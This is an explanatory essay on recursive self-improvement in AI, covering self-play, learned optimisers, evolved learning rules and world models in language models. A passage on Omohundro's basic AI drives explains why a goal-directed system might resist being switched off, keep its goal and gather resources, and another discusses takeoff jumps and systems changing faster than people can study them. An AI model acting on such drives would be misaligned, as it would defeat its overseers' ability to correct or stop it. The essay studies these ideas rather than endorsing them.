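Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. These times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games in parallel. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games they produced in four hours.

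ChessBase's *The future is here* reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against Stockfish, at a minute per move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match with three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. It gave up pieces for long-term advantages more readily than other chess programs, and in shogi it sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against established theory.

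MuZero had to learn how its actions would change the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it to turn its observations into an internal state and predict how that state would change after an imagined move. The internal state only had to support good predictions of rewards, good moves and the eventual outcome, so it did not have to resemble the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari games.

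Nobody had programmed MuZero's model of the game or specified which features it should represent. This is some evidence that hill-climbing can find a way to model the game more easily than programmers can write one. The model also still worked when MuZero searched much deeper than it had in training. In Go, it matched the performance of a perfect model even with about 100 times as much thinking time. But DeepMind had built in the planning procedure and the goal of maximising reward, so MuZero learned only the modelling by itself.

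### What chess engines kept

The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero evaluated a position by adding up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Experts had written the features, and their weights were tuned both by hand and automatically. Stockfish made up for this simple evaluation with speed, examining 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined 80,000 and used its network to select the promising ones.

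Hand-tuning continued to improve Stockfish after its loss to AlphaZero. According to Stockfish's developers, version 11, which still used the old method, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost. In August 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, an idea that came from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that this gained more than 80 Elo. The engine kept its own fast search, so it adopted learned evaluation without the rest of AlphaZero's design.

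Volunteers set out to replicate AlphaZero in an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero. It was competing with the top engines by December 2018, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Stockfish's developers trained version 14 partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and in 2024 they removed the handcrafted evaluation from Stockfish 16.1. The training data for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, includes hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

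Stockfish has also improved by hill-climbing. Contributors can propose changes to any part of the program and test each one over tens of thousands of games, whereas AlphaZero's loop could adjust only its network's weights. Stockfish gained about 80 Elo a year from 2016 to version 14.

### Why the loop levels off

AlphaZero overtakes Stockfish in chess less than halfway through its training run, and its published rating rises only slightly after that. Draws are so common at that level that ratings understate further progress, but the gains clearly slow down.

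One likely reason is that a network of fixed size can't learn everything the search finds. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played the network's first suggestion. More training could not put all of that improvement into the weights. In Atari, search added little. MuZero's scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations per move, and it played well with only one.

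Games also limit how far a program can improve. Experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and if so, a program that never loses cannot improve its results against a perfect opponent.

Self-play worked so well partly because each game took little compute to run and score, so a program could play millions of games without a person judging any of them. Each player also faced an opponent of its own strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little about which moves were better than others. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same pace, so wins and losses stay informative.

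AlphaZero was also limited in domain. It was general only across games like Go, chess and shogi, in which both players can see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss, though *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls it the first program to be both general and strong. Poker, where players hide their cards, was outside MuZero's scope. For problems like running a company or curing a disease, no simulator can play out a million attempts and score them correctly. DeepMind acknowledged in 2018 that highly skilled systems often failed when a task changed slightly.

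### The 2017 exchange

AlphaGo Zero revived the debate that Yudkowsky and Hanson had begun in 2008. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took it as evidence for his side. Hanson had argued that accumulated knowledge mattered more than architecture, yet AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessor with a simpler design and without centuries of human knowledge about Go. Yudkowsky also pointed out that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement of the kind he had described.

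Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go was a closed system well suited to self-play. But he noted that people had needed centuries to learn the game under the same conditions. If Hanson now argued that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly, Yudkowsky wanted him to state this as a new, testable assumption.

Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most software still combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any system that could do most of the work in an economy. He thought a single capable system built from one simple tool was weak evidence about whether a small project could outgrow the rest of the world, and that the complexity of the broadest systems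 would be better evidence.

Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. AlphaZero and MuZero handled more games with less built-in knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But volunteers adopted DeepMind's methods within about a year, and DeepMind's lead in chess did not last, which fits Hanson's view that ideas spread to other developers.

### Self-play for language models

Researchers have since tried to run a similar loop with language models, which work in a much wider domain. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another tries to solve them. The solver answers each problem several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The question-writer gets the highest reward when about half the answers agree, which is meant to keep the problems near the limit of the solver's ability. The majority vote partly serves the purpose of AlphaZero's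 search, because it is often better than a single attempt. But R-Zero has no equivalent of the rules of a game to check whether the majority answer is correct.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a small model and measured its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. They compared it with their own method, R-Quest:

| | Starting model | Best score in rounds 1–5 | Round 10 |
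|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 46.2 | 49.1 | 34.6 |
| R-Quest | 46.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 |

R-Zero's performance peaked in the third round and then fell well below its starting point. Li and colleagues sampled its problems and found that the share that were valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero kept only problems on which the solver's answers partly disagreed, and this raised the share of invalid problems, because missing or contradictory conditions also produce disagreement. Only about 28% of the problems it kept in the fifth round were valid. Many were also the same few tasks with different wording or numbers.

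To test whether the invalid problems did harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 1,273 problems, identical except that one contained repaired versions of the 507 invalid problems. The model scored 49.9 when trained on the repaired set and 46.5 when trained on the other.

Before self-play begins, R-Quest trains the solver to reject invalid problems. It also uses a frozen copy of the original model to detect repetition. It avoided the collapse, but nearly all its gains came in the first five rounds, and the next five added only about 0.3 points. The solver's initial training in spotting invalid problems also relied on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model.

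Other recent work has found similar limits. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play training for language models often collapses after early gains, and attributes the collapse to hidden repetition. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) tested a different method for six rounds, and its gains levelled off after the third. The paper argues that such methods are a form of imitation and so can't improve indefinitely.

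Self-play has been more successful in programming, according to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025). One copy of a model writes a program, another writes tests for it, and a computer runs them. This is closer to a board game, where scoring is exact and takes little computation. Tests are still a less reliable measure of success than the rules of chess, which define winning, because a program can pass every test and still not do what its user wanted.

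## Learned optimisers that train themselves

AlphaZero's network improved over millions of games, but its designers had fixed the rule that turned those games into new weights. Some researchers have tried to replace such hand-written rules with learned ones. If a learned rule can then help train its own replacement, the system is improving its own training method. Good's argument depends on this step, which self-play does not include.

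### Replacing the hand-written rule

In machine learning, "optimiser" usually has a narrower meaning than any search process. It is the rule that turns information about a network's errors into changes to its weights. The simplest one is:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Gradient descent uses the gradient, the rate at which the error rises as a weight increases, to move each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to adjust the step for each weight. A learned optimiser replaces such formulas with a small neural network that takes in each weight's gradient and some recent history, and outputs the change to make to that weight.

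Training a learned optimiser takes two loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimiser trains an ordinary network on some task. The outer loop measures how well that training went and adjusts the learned optimiser's weights so that it does better next time. The outer loop also needs an optimiser, normally a hand-designed one such as Adam.

Suppose a learned optimiser has only one adjustable number, its step size s, and its task is to reduce the error w²/2, starting from w = 1. The gradient is w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − s. Ten steps leave w at 0.35 if s is 0.1, and at 0.001 if s is 0.5. If s is 1, a single step takes w to 0, so the outer loop will push s towards 1. But if the next task has the error 3w²/2, the gradient is 3w, and a step size of 1 multiplies w by −2 each time. After ten steps w is 1,024, so the step size that was best for the first task increases the error on the second.

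*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes earlier learned optimisers as brittle and bad at generalising, and reports better results from training on a large and diverse set of tasks. Although the researchers had used a hand-designed optimiser to train their learned one, they then used the learned one to train new learned optimisers from scratch. They compared this to a "self-hosting" compiler, which can compile its own source code.

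### Optimisers that update one another

In 2021, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google removed the hand-designed optimiser from the process altogether. Their loop works roughly as follows:

1. A population of learned optimisers starts with random weights, so their updates are worthless at first.
2. Each member trains networks on some tasks, and the results indicate how its own weights should change.
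3. A learned optimiser from the population, instead of Adam, turns this information into new weights.
4. A procedure called population-based training compares the members and replaces weaker ones with copies of stronger ones.
5. The improved members make better updates, including to one another.

The one-number optimiser shows why such a loop would start slowly. Suppose it takes a single step from w = 1, which leaves an error of (1 − s)²/2. If it uses its own rule to update s, each update increases s by s × (1 − s). The table compares this with two fixed outer rules, one with the step size kept at the initial 0.01 and one with it set by a person to 0.5. This example is for teaching and does not model the experiment.

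| Updates | s when it trains itself | s with the outer step fixed at 0.01 | s with the outer step fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.753 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.938 |
| 6 | 0.474 | 0.068 | 0.985 |
| 8 | 0.924 | 0.086 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.999 |

The self-trainer nearly doubles s with each of the first few updates, then slows down as s approaches 1, because no step size does better on this task. It stays far behind the sensible hand-set rule for most of the run and overtakes it only at the very end. It also depends on a lucky starting value. If s begins at −0.01, the optimiser steps uphill and makes the same error when updating itself, so after ten updates s is about −26,600. A population would probably contain some members that start in the right direction, and selection can discard the others.

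Metz and colleagues reported that their randomly initialised optimisers made slow progress at first, then entered a positive feedback loop and rapidly got better at training themselves. Acceleration alone would not prove there was a feedback loop, since networks often learn slowly and then quickly under a fixed optimiser. But a random network's updates are about as likely to do harm as good, so if the optimisers had never got better at training, little except selection could have improved the population. A swap test between an early and a late member would be unusually easy, because the optimiser is a small, separate network.

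The feedback effect is a speed-up relative to the population's own slow start. Whether self-training is worthwhile depends on how it compares with using Adam in the outer loop, given equal computing power. As the table shows, a loop can accelerate sharply and still perform worse than a good hand-designed rule for most of its run.

Of the cases considered so far, this one comes closest to compounding, but it can't go on indefinitely with the same tasks. Once the optimisers are close to the best that a small network can do on those tasks, getting better at training optimisers can barely improve them. People wrote the population-based procedure and chose the tasks, the score and the network's layout, so the loop could change only the numbers inside the network.

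### What developers of large models use

Learned optimisers have become more practical since then, but mainly because people have found better ways to train them. VeLO, a well-known one from 2022, needed a large number of highly diverse training tasks, according to *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025). *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) presents ELO-Celo2, which takes much less compute to train. The researchers trained it on four simple image tasks, using networks with a single layer of 32 units and a hand-designed optimiser as an "expert". It beat a well-tuned version of Adam on every larger task they tried, but on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, the hand-designed optimiser Muon reached a lower error.

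*Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 language models that scored highest on one index, and the optimiser used to train each one where the developer disclosed it. Every disclosed optimiser was a variant of Adam or Muon. Learned optimisers will have to be good enough for developers to choose them before they can speed up AI development through a feedback loop.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

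A learned optimiser still relies on a neural network and a gradient, but Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) assumed neither in *AutoML-Zero*. They represented a learning algorithm as a program with three parts: one sets up its memory, one makes a prediction, and one learns from the correct answer. Each part was a list of instructions drawn from 65 mathematical operations, most of them at high-school level. They deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

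The search started with empty programs. In each cycle, it picked a few programs at random from a population, copied the best one and mutated the copy, usually by adding, removing or altering an instruction. It then removed the oldest program from the population.

Good programs are rare in this space. For linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data, only about one random program in ten million did better than the textbook method. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random sampling on this task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

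Real and colleagues then generated data from small neural networks with random weights and used evolution to search for programs that could reproduce it. When the search used a single network, the winning program contained that network's weights. When it used many, no fixed set of weights would work, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network. As with the evolved networks that had to tell food from poison, learning appeared only once a shortcut no longer worked. But here the researchers had limited the operations to those that such networks need.

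They lifted that restriction for the main experiments, in which the programs learned to tell pairs of image classes apart, such as two kinds of animal. On pairings of classes that the search had not used, the evolved program beat a simple neural network in 13 of 20 experiments. The researchers tuned the best program and tested it on full-sized images:

| Algorithm | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|
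| Logistic regression, hand-designed | 77.7% |
| Two-layer neural network, hand-designed | 82.2% |
| Best evolved program | 84.1% |

The evolved program added noise to its inputs, multiplied input features together, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made predictions with the sum of all its past weights. Researchers already knew versions of these techniques, but nobody had put them in the program.

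Evolution also adapted the programs to particular difficulties. When Real and colleagues shortened training, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 runs with longer training. When the programs had to distinguish ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs evolved programs that calculate the learning rate from the average of the weights, though the researchers don't know why this helps.

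These results took a lot of computation. The main experiments used 10,000 processes, each on its own processor core, and a typical run lasted five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, that is roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs, including duplicates. The search produced a program that scored about two percentage points higher than a simple neural network, at a time when far better networks existed. The programs could not contain loops or handle several examples at once, so they could not use some of the techniques those networks depend on.

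Real and colleagues cite Lenat's EURISKO as an early attempt at programs that improve themselves, and say they dropped the requirement of self-improvement. The learning algorithms that evolution found played no part in running the evolution. People wrote the selection and mutation rules, which stayed the same throughout, and had to rework some of the evolved code by hand before it worked well on new tasks.

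### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, as in AlphaZero and MuZero. The agent's learning rule determines what the agent predicts, such as its future reward, and how it uses those predictions to choose better actions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a system that learned such a rule from toy environments. The rule included a learned substitute for the usual estimate of future reward. It also worked on Atari games, which are much more complex, though it performed below the leading algorithms.

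A larger version, DiscoRL, followed five years later (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). Its learning rule is a neural network called the meta-network. Each agent makes some predictions whose meaning nobody has specified in advance. The meta-network takes in the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and sets targets for what the agent should do and predict next time. It starts with random weights, so its targets aren't useful at first.

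The outer loop runs many agents at once, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. It then works backwards through the agents' updates to calculate how a small change in the meta-network would have affected their later rewards. The outer loop uses this "meta-gradient" to adjust the meta-network. Some of the unspecified predictions came to indicate upcoming large rewards and moments when the agent would be unsure what to do.

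DeepMind trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on those games plus two further collections called ProcGen and DMLab-30. The environments that each rule had not seen during discovery are the important test:

| Rule | Trained on | Tested on unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | Atari | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

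Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some not used in discovery. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used in discovery, and adding more varied and complex environments produced better rules. This is much stronger evidence of generality than AlphaZero provides, because a rule discovered on one set of games could be used to train new agents on others.

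But DiscoRL's meta-network never trains a meta-network. People wrote the meta-gradient method that improves it and chose its architecture and training environments. DiscoRL therefore still relies on a fixed learning rule, which now trains the meta-network instead of the agent.

Later tests show that the discovered rule's advantage depends on the setting. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, an independent researcher's small-scale follow-up, trained new agents with Disco103 and with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that DeepMind published in 2015. He also used DiscoRL's method to train a rule of his own, on 16 games that random neural networks generated. These are average scores on six games designed by people, where higher is better:

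| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN in only two of the six. The comparison put Disco103 at a disadvantage, because DeepMind had developed it with larger agents that learned from images over far longer runs, whereas the agents here were small and read the Atari games' memory directly. GREMLIN's games are interesting because a program can generate them without limit, and a shortage of good environments could otherwise hold back this kind of discovery. GREMLIN came close to DQN on new games from the same generator but lagged well behind it on most of the human-made games. Gaspard had the resources for only one discovery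 run, so it is unclear whether more training or more varied games would close the gap.

Results for Disco103 also show that a team's score can hide what a learning rule has done. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) presents discovered rules as a step towards recursive self-improvement. Luo and Li trained pairs of agents to navigate together, and in short runs the team's score rose by 1.07. When they paired the trained Disco103 agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The apparent progress came from the partner and from habits that worked only within that pair. In runs eight times as long, Disco103 did better than a standard hand-designed method, including with unfamiliar partners.

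Other recent work uses language models to write the rules. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) has a model propose learning rules as code, which an evolutionary search tests. The network, optimiser and training settings stay fixed. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from three standard algorithms, including DQN, and reports edits that let agents complete tasks on which the original code failed. The proposals draw on what the language model has learned about programming, so the search is less random than AutoML-Zero's, but it still selects rules by their results in training. In both cases, people wrote the evolutionary procedure.

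### A model in which search widens as it succeeds

The outer rule stayed fixed in all these projects, apart from one part of the 2021 experiment. A simple computer model explores what might happen if a better optimiser could also search more widely for its successor. niplav (2020), in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, represents possible algorithms as points on a grid and gives each one a value for its intelligence, using a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges. An AI starts at a random point and can improve in three ways:

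1. It buys hardware, which multiplies its intelligence by 1.001 at each step.
2. It climbs to a neighbouring point if that one is higher.
3. It searches every point in a block around its position and moves to the best one.

The third way produces the jumps, because the size of the block grows roughly with the square of the AI's intelligence. Suppose the grid is a single line and the AI is on a local peak with a value of 20, 900 places from a point with a value of 80. The AI can search as far as its intelligence squared, so it needs an intelligence of 30 to reach that point. Hardware improvements take about 406 steps to raise its intelligence to 30, and nothing else changes during that time. Its intelligence then jumps from 30 to 120, which extends its search to 14,400 places, where it may find an even higher value.

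niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids. Nine runs had at least one jump after the first step, and one had three. In one run, a jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. Hardware multiplied intelligence by less than eight over an entire run. Jumps seemed more common and larger on bigger grids, though 14 runs are too few to establish this.

In the model, gradual growth can lead to sudden jumps, but this relies on generous assumptions. The model assumes that the AI can search a million points as quickly as ten. If search time were proportional to the number of points, a smarter AI would search more points but wait longer for each result. The model also assumes that more intelligence always means a wider search and that the AI can adopt a new algorithm instantly. On a landscape with only one peak, simple hill-climbing would reach the top without a long wait followed by a sudden jump.

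The landscape is the least realistic part, as niplav acknowledges. The terrain generator gives nearby points similar values and almost never assigns zero, whereas most real algorithms would have no intelligence. The largest grid had 43 million points. In AutoML-Zero's search space, 43 million random programs would contain only about four that beat the textbook method for fitting a line. In a space that sparse, an AI might have to widen its search enormously before it found anything, or might never find anything, so jumps would be larger but much rarer.

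### Would self-optimising systems be harder to understand?

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued in 2021 that deep learning is moving towards systems that optimise their own learning. In his view, machines have gradually taken over design work from people. Networks now learn the features that people once designed for programs to look for. He expected the same to happen to network layouts and learning rules, with systems that add parts to themselves, compress others and predict how a change will affect their training. He feared that such systems would change faster than people could study them, perhaps in a decade or more but well within a century. Researchers would then have to rely on AI systems they already trusted to interpret the new ones.

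One commenter on his post added that a self-improving system may achieve very little until people no longer design any part of it by hand, and then improve suddenly, because each hand-designed part limits the speed of the whole loop. The remaining human-written rules in DiscoRL and the 2021 experiment might be such limits, although removing them would help only if the loop could find better ones.

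Quintin Pope objected that self-optimising systems might be easier to interpret than current ones. Today's language models pass everything through the same series of layers, which mixes different kinds of computation. Brains have specialised regions, and Pope expected self-optimising systems to develop them too. He also doubted that the designs of these systems would keep changing quickly, since brains are similar enough across species that an expert on human brains could adapt to studying squirrel brains.

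Pope also argued that the parts of a network have to be able to interpret one another's representations. This encourages consistent internal representations, which researchers can sometimes read with the network's own output layer. He cited an experiment in which researchers edited a model's stored knowledge so that it named London as the capital of France, though the method didn't always work. He also suggested training a large model so that smaller models can easily learn to imitate its internal workings, which he hoped would also make those workings easier for people to understand.

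Cannell replied that brain regions specialise largely because long connections between neurons use a lot of resources, and that ordinary computers don't have this constraint. He added that a computer from the 1950s and one from 2021 both produce output that people can read, yet the newer one is far harder to understand in depth. But he described his post as a worst case and was not convinced that interpretability would fail. Much of the remaining disagreement was about cost, because each new design might need fresh study that developers may not want to pay for.

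How easily people can understand a learned rule seems to depend partly on its form. DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so researchers have to use experiments to infer what its predictions mean. AutoML-Zero's rules are short programs, but Real and colleagues still had to strip out redundant instructions and remove pieces one at a time to see what each did. *RLDISCOVER* reports changes that people can read and test as code, such as a schedule that depends on training progress. A system can therefore learn how to learn and still produce readable rules if its designers make it search among programs instead of weights.

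## Language models, where modelling and goals were not hand-coded

AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL discovered their own learning rules, but people decided what counted as success. In 2013, users of the forum LessWrong argued about how much else people would have to specify in a general AI. Alexander Kruel, a blogger who doubted MIRI's warnings, thought programmers would have to build in drives such as self-preservation. Rob Bensinger, who later helped write MIRI's defence of its 2008 position, thought these drives would follow from almost any demanding goal. Language models have since become important evidence on this question, because their developers did not write down what the models know or how they should handle each situation.

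### Are drives extra parts of a design?

Kruel's case ran roughly as follows:

1. A system can tell whether a change to itself is an improvement only if it has a definite goal. A chess program has one, because the rules define checkmate.
2. "Survive", "gather resources" and "become more intelligent" have no such definition. They are more like "be a better mathematician than Terence Tao" than like "win at chess".
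3. Programmers can try to build a machine that excels at chess or mathematics without giving it any of these drives. Each drive is therefore extra complexity that somebody would have to want and then manage to build.
4. A dangerous seed AI would need makers who succeed at specifying these vague drives and yet fail to make the system do what they want, which is an unlikely combination.

Kruel thought most of the difficulty lay in deciding what to optimise. Evolution produced cats without aiming to, but an AI trying to create a "quck" (a word he made up) first needs a definition of one.

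Bensinger replied that complicated behaviour can follow from a simple assumption. If a system models the world and chooses actions that lead to its goal, most of its plans will include staying in operation, without anyone programming that in. Most goals that require great intelligence are also easier to reach with more resources. People win at chess even though they did not evolve to seek checkmate. He also said that Kruel had shown at most that general AI would be hard to build, not that it would be safe once built.

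The list of drives came from Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called them drives because they would be present unless something counteracted them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

| Drive | Why the chess robot would have it |
|---|---|
| Improve itself | A better algorithm raises its results in every later game |
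| Keep its goal | A future version with a different goal would not play chess |
| Make its preferences consistent | A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles until its money ran out |
| Stay switched on | A robot that is off plays no games |
| Gain resources | More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal |

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, a system might give itself the goal of taking revenge, even to its own detriment, if showing this goal to an opponent would deter an attack. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also lists self-limiting goals as exceptions, such as the goal of using as few resources as possible.

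Omohundro's argument does not depend on instinct and would apply to a single machine with no ancestors or rivals. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* discusses a separate argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection among AI systems to give them the drives for survival and dominance that evolved animals have.

But his argument depends on defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal in the world. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person but does nothing to protect itself, because it plans only over board positions, which don't include an off switch. To protect itself, a system needs a model of the world that includes itself, and it needs to choose actions by their consequences. Bensinger and Kruel could not settle in 2013 whether a hill-climber would produce either of these without someone designing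 it.

### Knowledge by hand and knowledge from text

Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt to write a model of the world by hand. His staff used a logical language to enter common-sense facts, such as that people stop buying things after they die. By one later estimate, the project took about 2,000 person-years and produced about 30 million rules.

Cyc could link its rules into long arguments and show every step. In a well-known demonstration, it searched for a picture of a happy person and found one with a caption about a man watching his daughter take her first steps. The caption didn't mention happiness, so Cyc had to infer it from what it had been told about parents and children. But it never reached the stage Lenat was aiming for, where it would learn mostly by reading.

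In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson defended Cyc, which was based on the lesson Lenat had drawn from EURISKO. On this view, AI systems learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge. People should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a system has enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson also thought researchers had been too willing to start each project from scratch instead of building one large, shared store of knowledge.

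Language models acquire their knowledge by learning to predict text. Developers give the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

Suppose a story reads: "Maria put her passport in the red bag and left the bag in the kitchen. Later she moved the passport to her coat. The passport is now in her ..." A model that has learned only which words tend to appear together might give "coat" a probability of 25%, for a penalty of 2 bits, while one that tracks the passport's location might give it 90%, for a penalty of 0.15 bits. There are far too many such stories to memorise, so gradient descent will tend to favour weights that track objects,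 even though nobody programmed the model to do so. The same pressure applies to text about chemistry, court cases or people's motives.

However, training pushes the model only towards better prediction. If a shallow pattern predicts the text equally well, training doesn't favour learning anything deeper. Similarly, Ellefsen's evolved networks didn't learn which food was safe while a simple trick scored as well.

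### Looking for a board inside a network

Researchers can check whether prediction produces a model of the world by training a network on a world small enough to describe completely. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the contents of a square depend on much of the game so far.

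Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT, the type of network behind many language models, on lists of Othello moves. The network, called Othello-GPT, had a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square that players can move to. They gave it no information about the rules, the colours or the board, not even that C4 is next to B4. DeepMind's MuZero had also learned to model games without being given their rules, but it was rewarded for winning, while Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move.

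After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy's error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%.

The researchers then tested whether the network's internal activity encoded the state of the board. They used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares when using activity from the trained network and about 26% when using activity from an untrained one.

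A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on 1,000 boards that could never arise in a real game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was evidently using its record of the board to choose moves.

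Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe, because a simple one that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the simple probe failed because it was trained to identify each disc's colour. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is more useful for working out legal moves. When they trained the simple probe to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", it got about 99.6% of them right. They could then change the network's record of a disc by adding a single vector to its activity, which worked about as well as the earlier method.

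Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't always rely on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the full board could be read. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

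Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model. With enough games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When Yuan and Søgaard mapped the internal features of one model onto those of another, they found a close match, which suggests that different designs reach a similar picture of the board. These are the error rates for one of the models, Mistral, trained from scratch on random games:

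| Training games | Errors predicting one move | Errors predicting two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 48.2% | 71.2% |
| 20,000 | 34.4% | 77.1% |
| 200,000 | 17.7% | 47.9% |
| 2 million | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| The full set | Under 0.1% | 3.0% |

A person can learn the rules of Othello in a few minutes, but this model still made an illegal move about one time in twelve after two million games. A programmer could write the rules in an afternoon, so hand-coding is much easier than learning from data for a world this simple. Learning has the advantage when nobody can write the rules down, as is the case for most of what people write about.

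A network can make good predictions about a more complicated world without having a coherent model of it. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through New York. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. General intelligence needs a model that works when conditions change, and good prediction doesn't guarantee one.

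### The bitter lesson and what people still choose

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes the system. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Cyc, which he didn't mention, seems to fit the pattern too. Sutton recommended two general methods, search and learning. He wanted AI systems that can make discoveries as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered.

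Some people concerned with AI safety had expected something similar. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) includes the view that the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, very unlike a system designed with safety in mind.

The history is less one-sided than Sutton's summary. Stockfish kept some of its handwritten evaluation for years after losing to AlphaZero. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people were still contributing knowledge. Convolutional networks, for instance, recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed their layout for that purpose.

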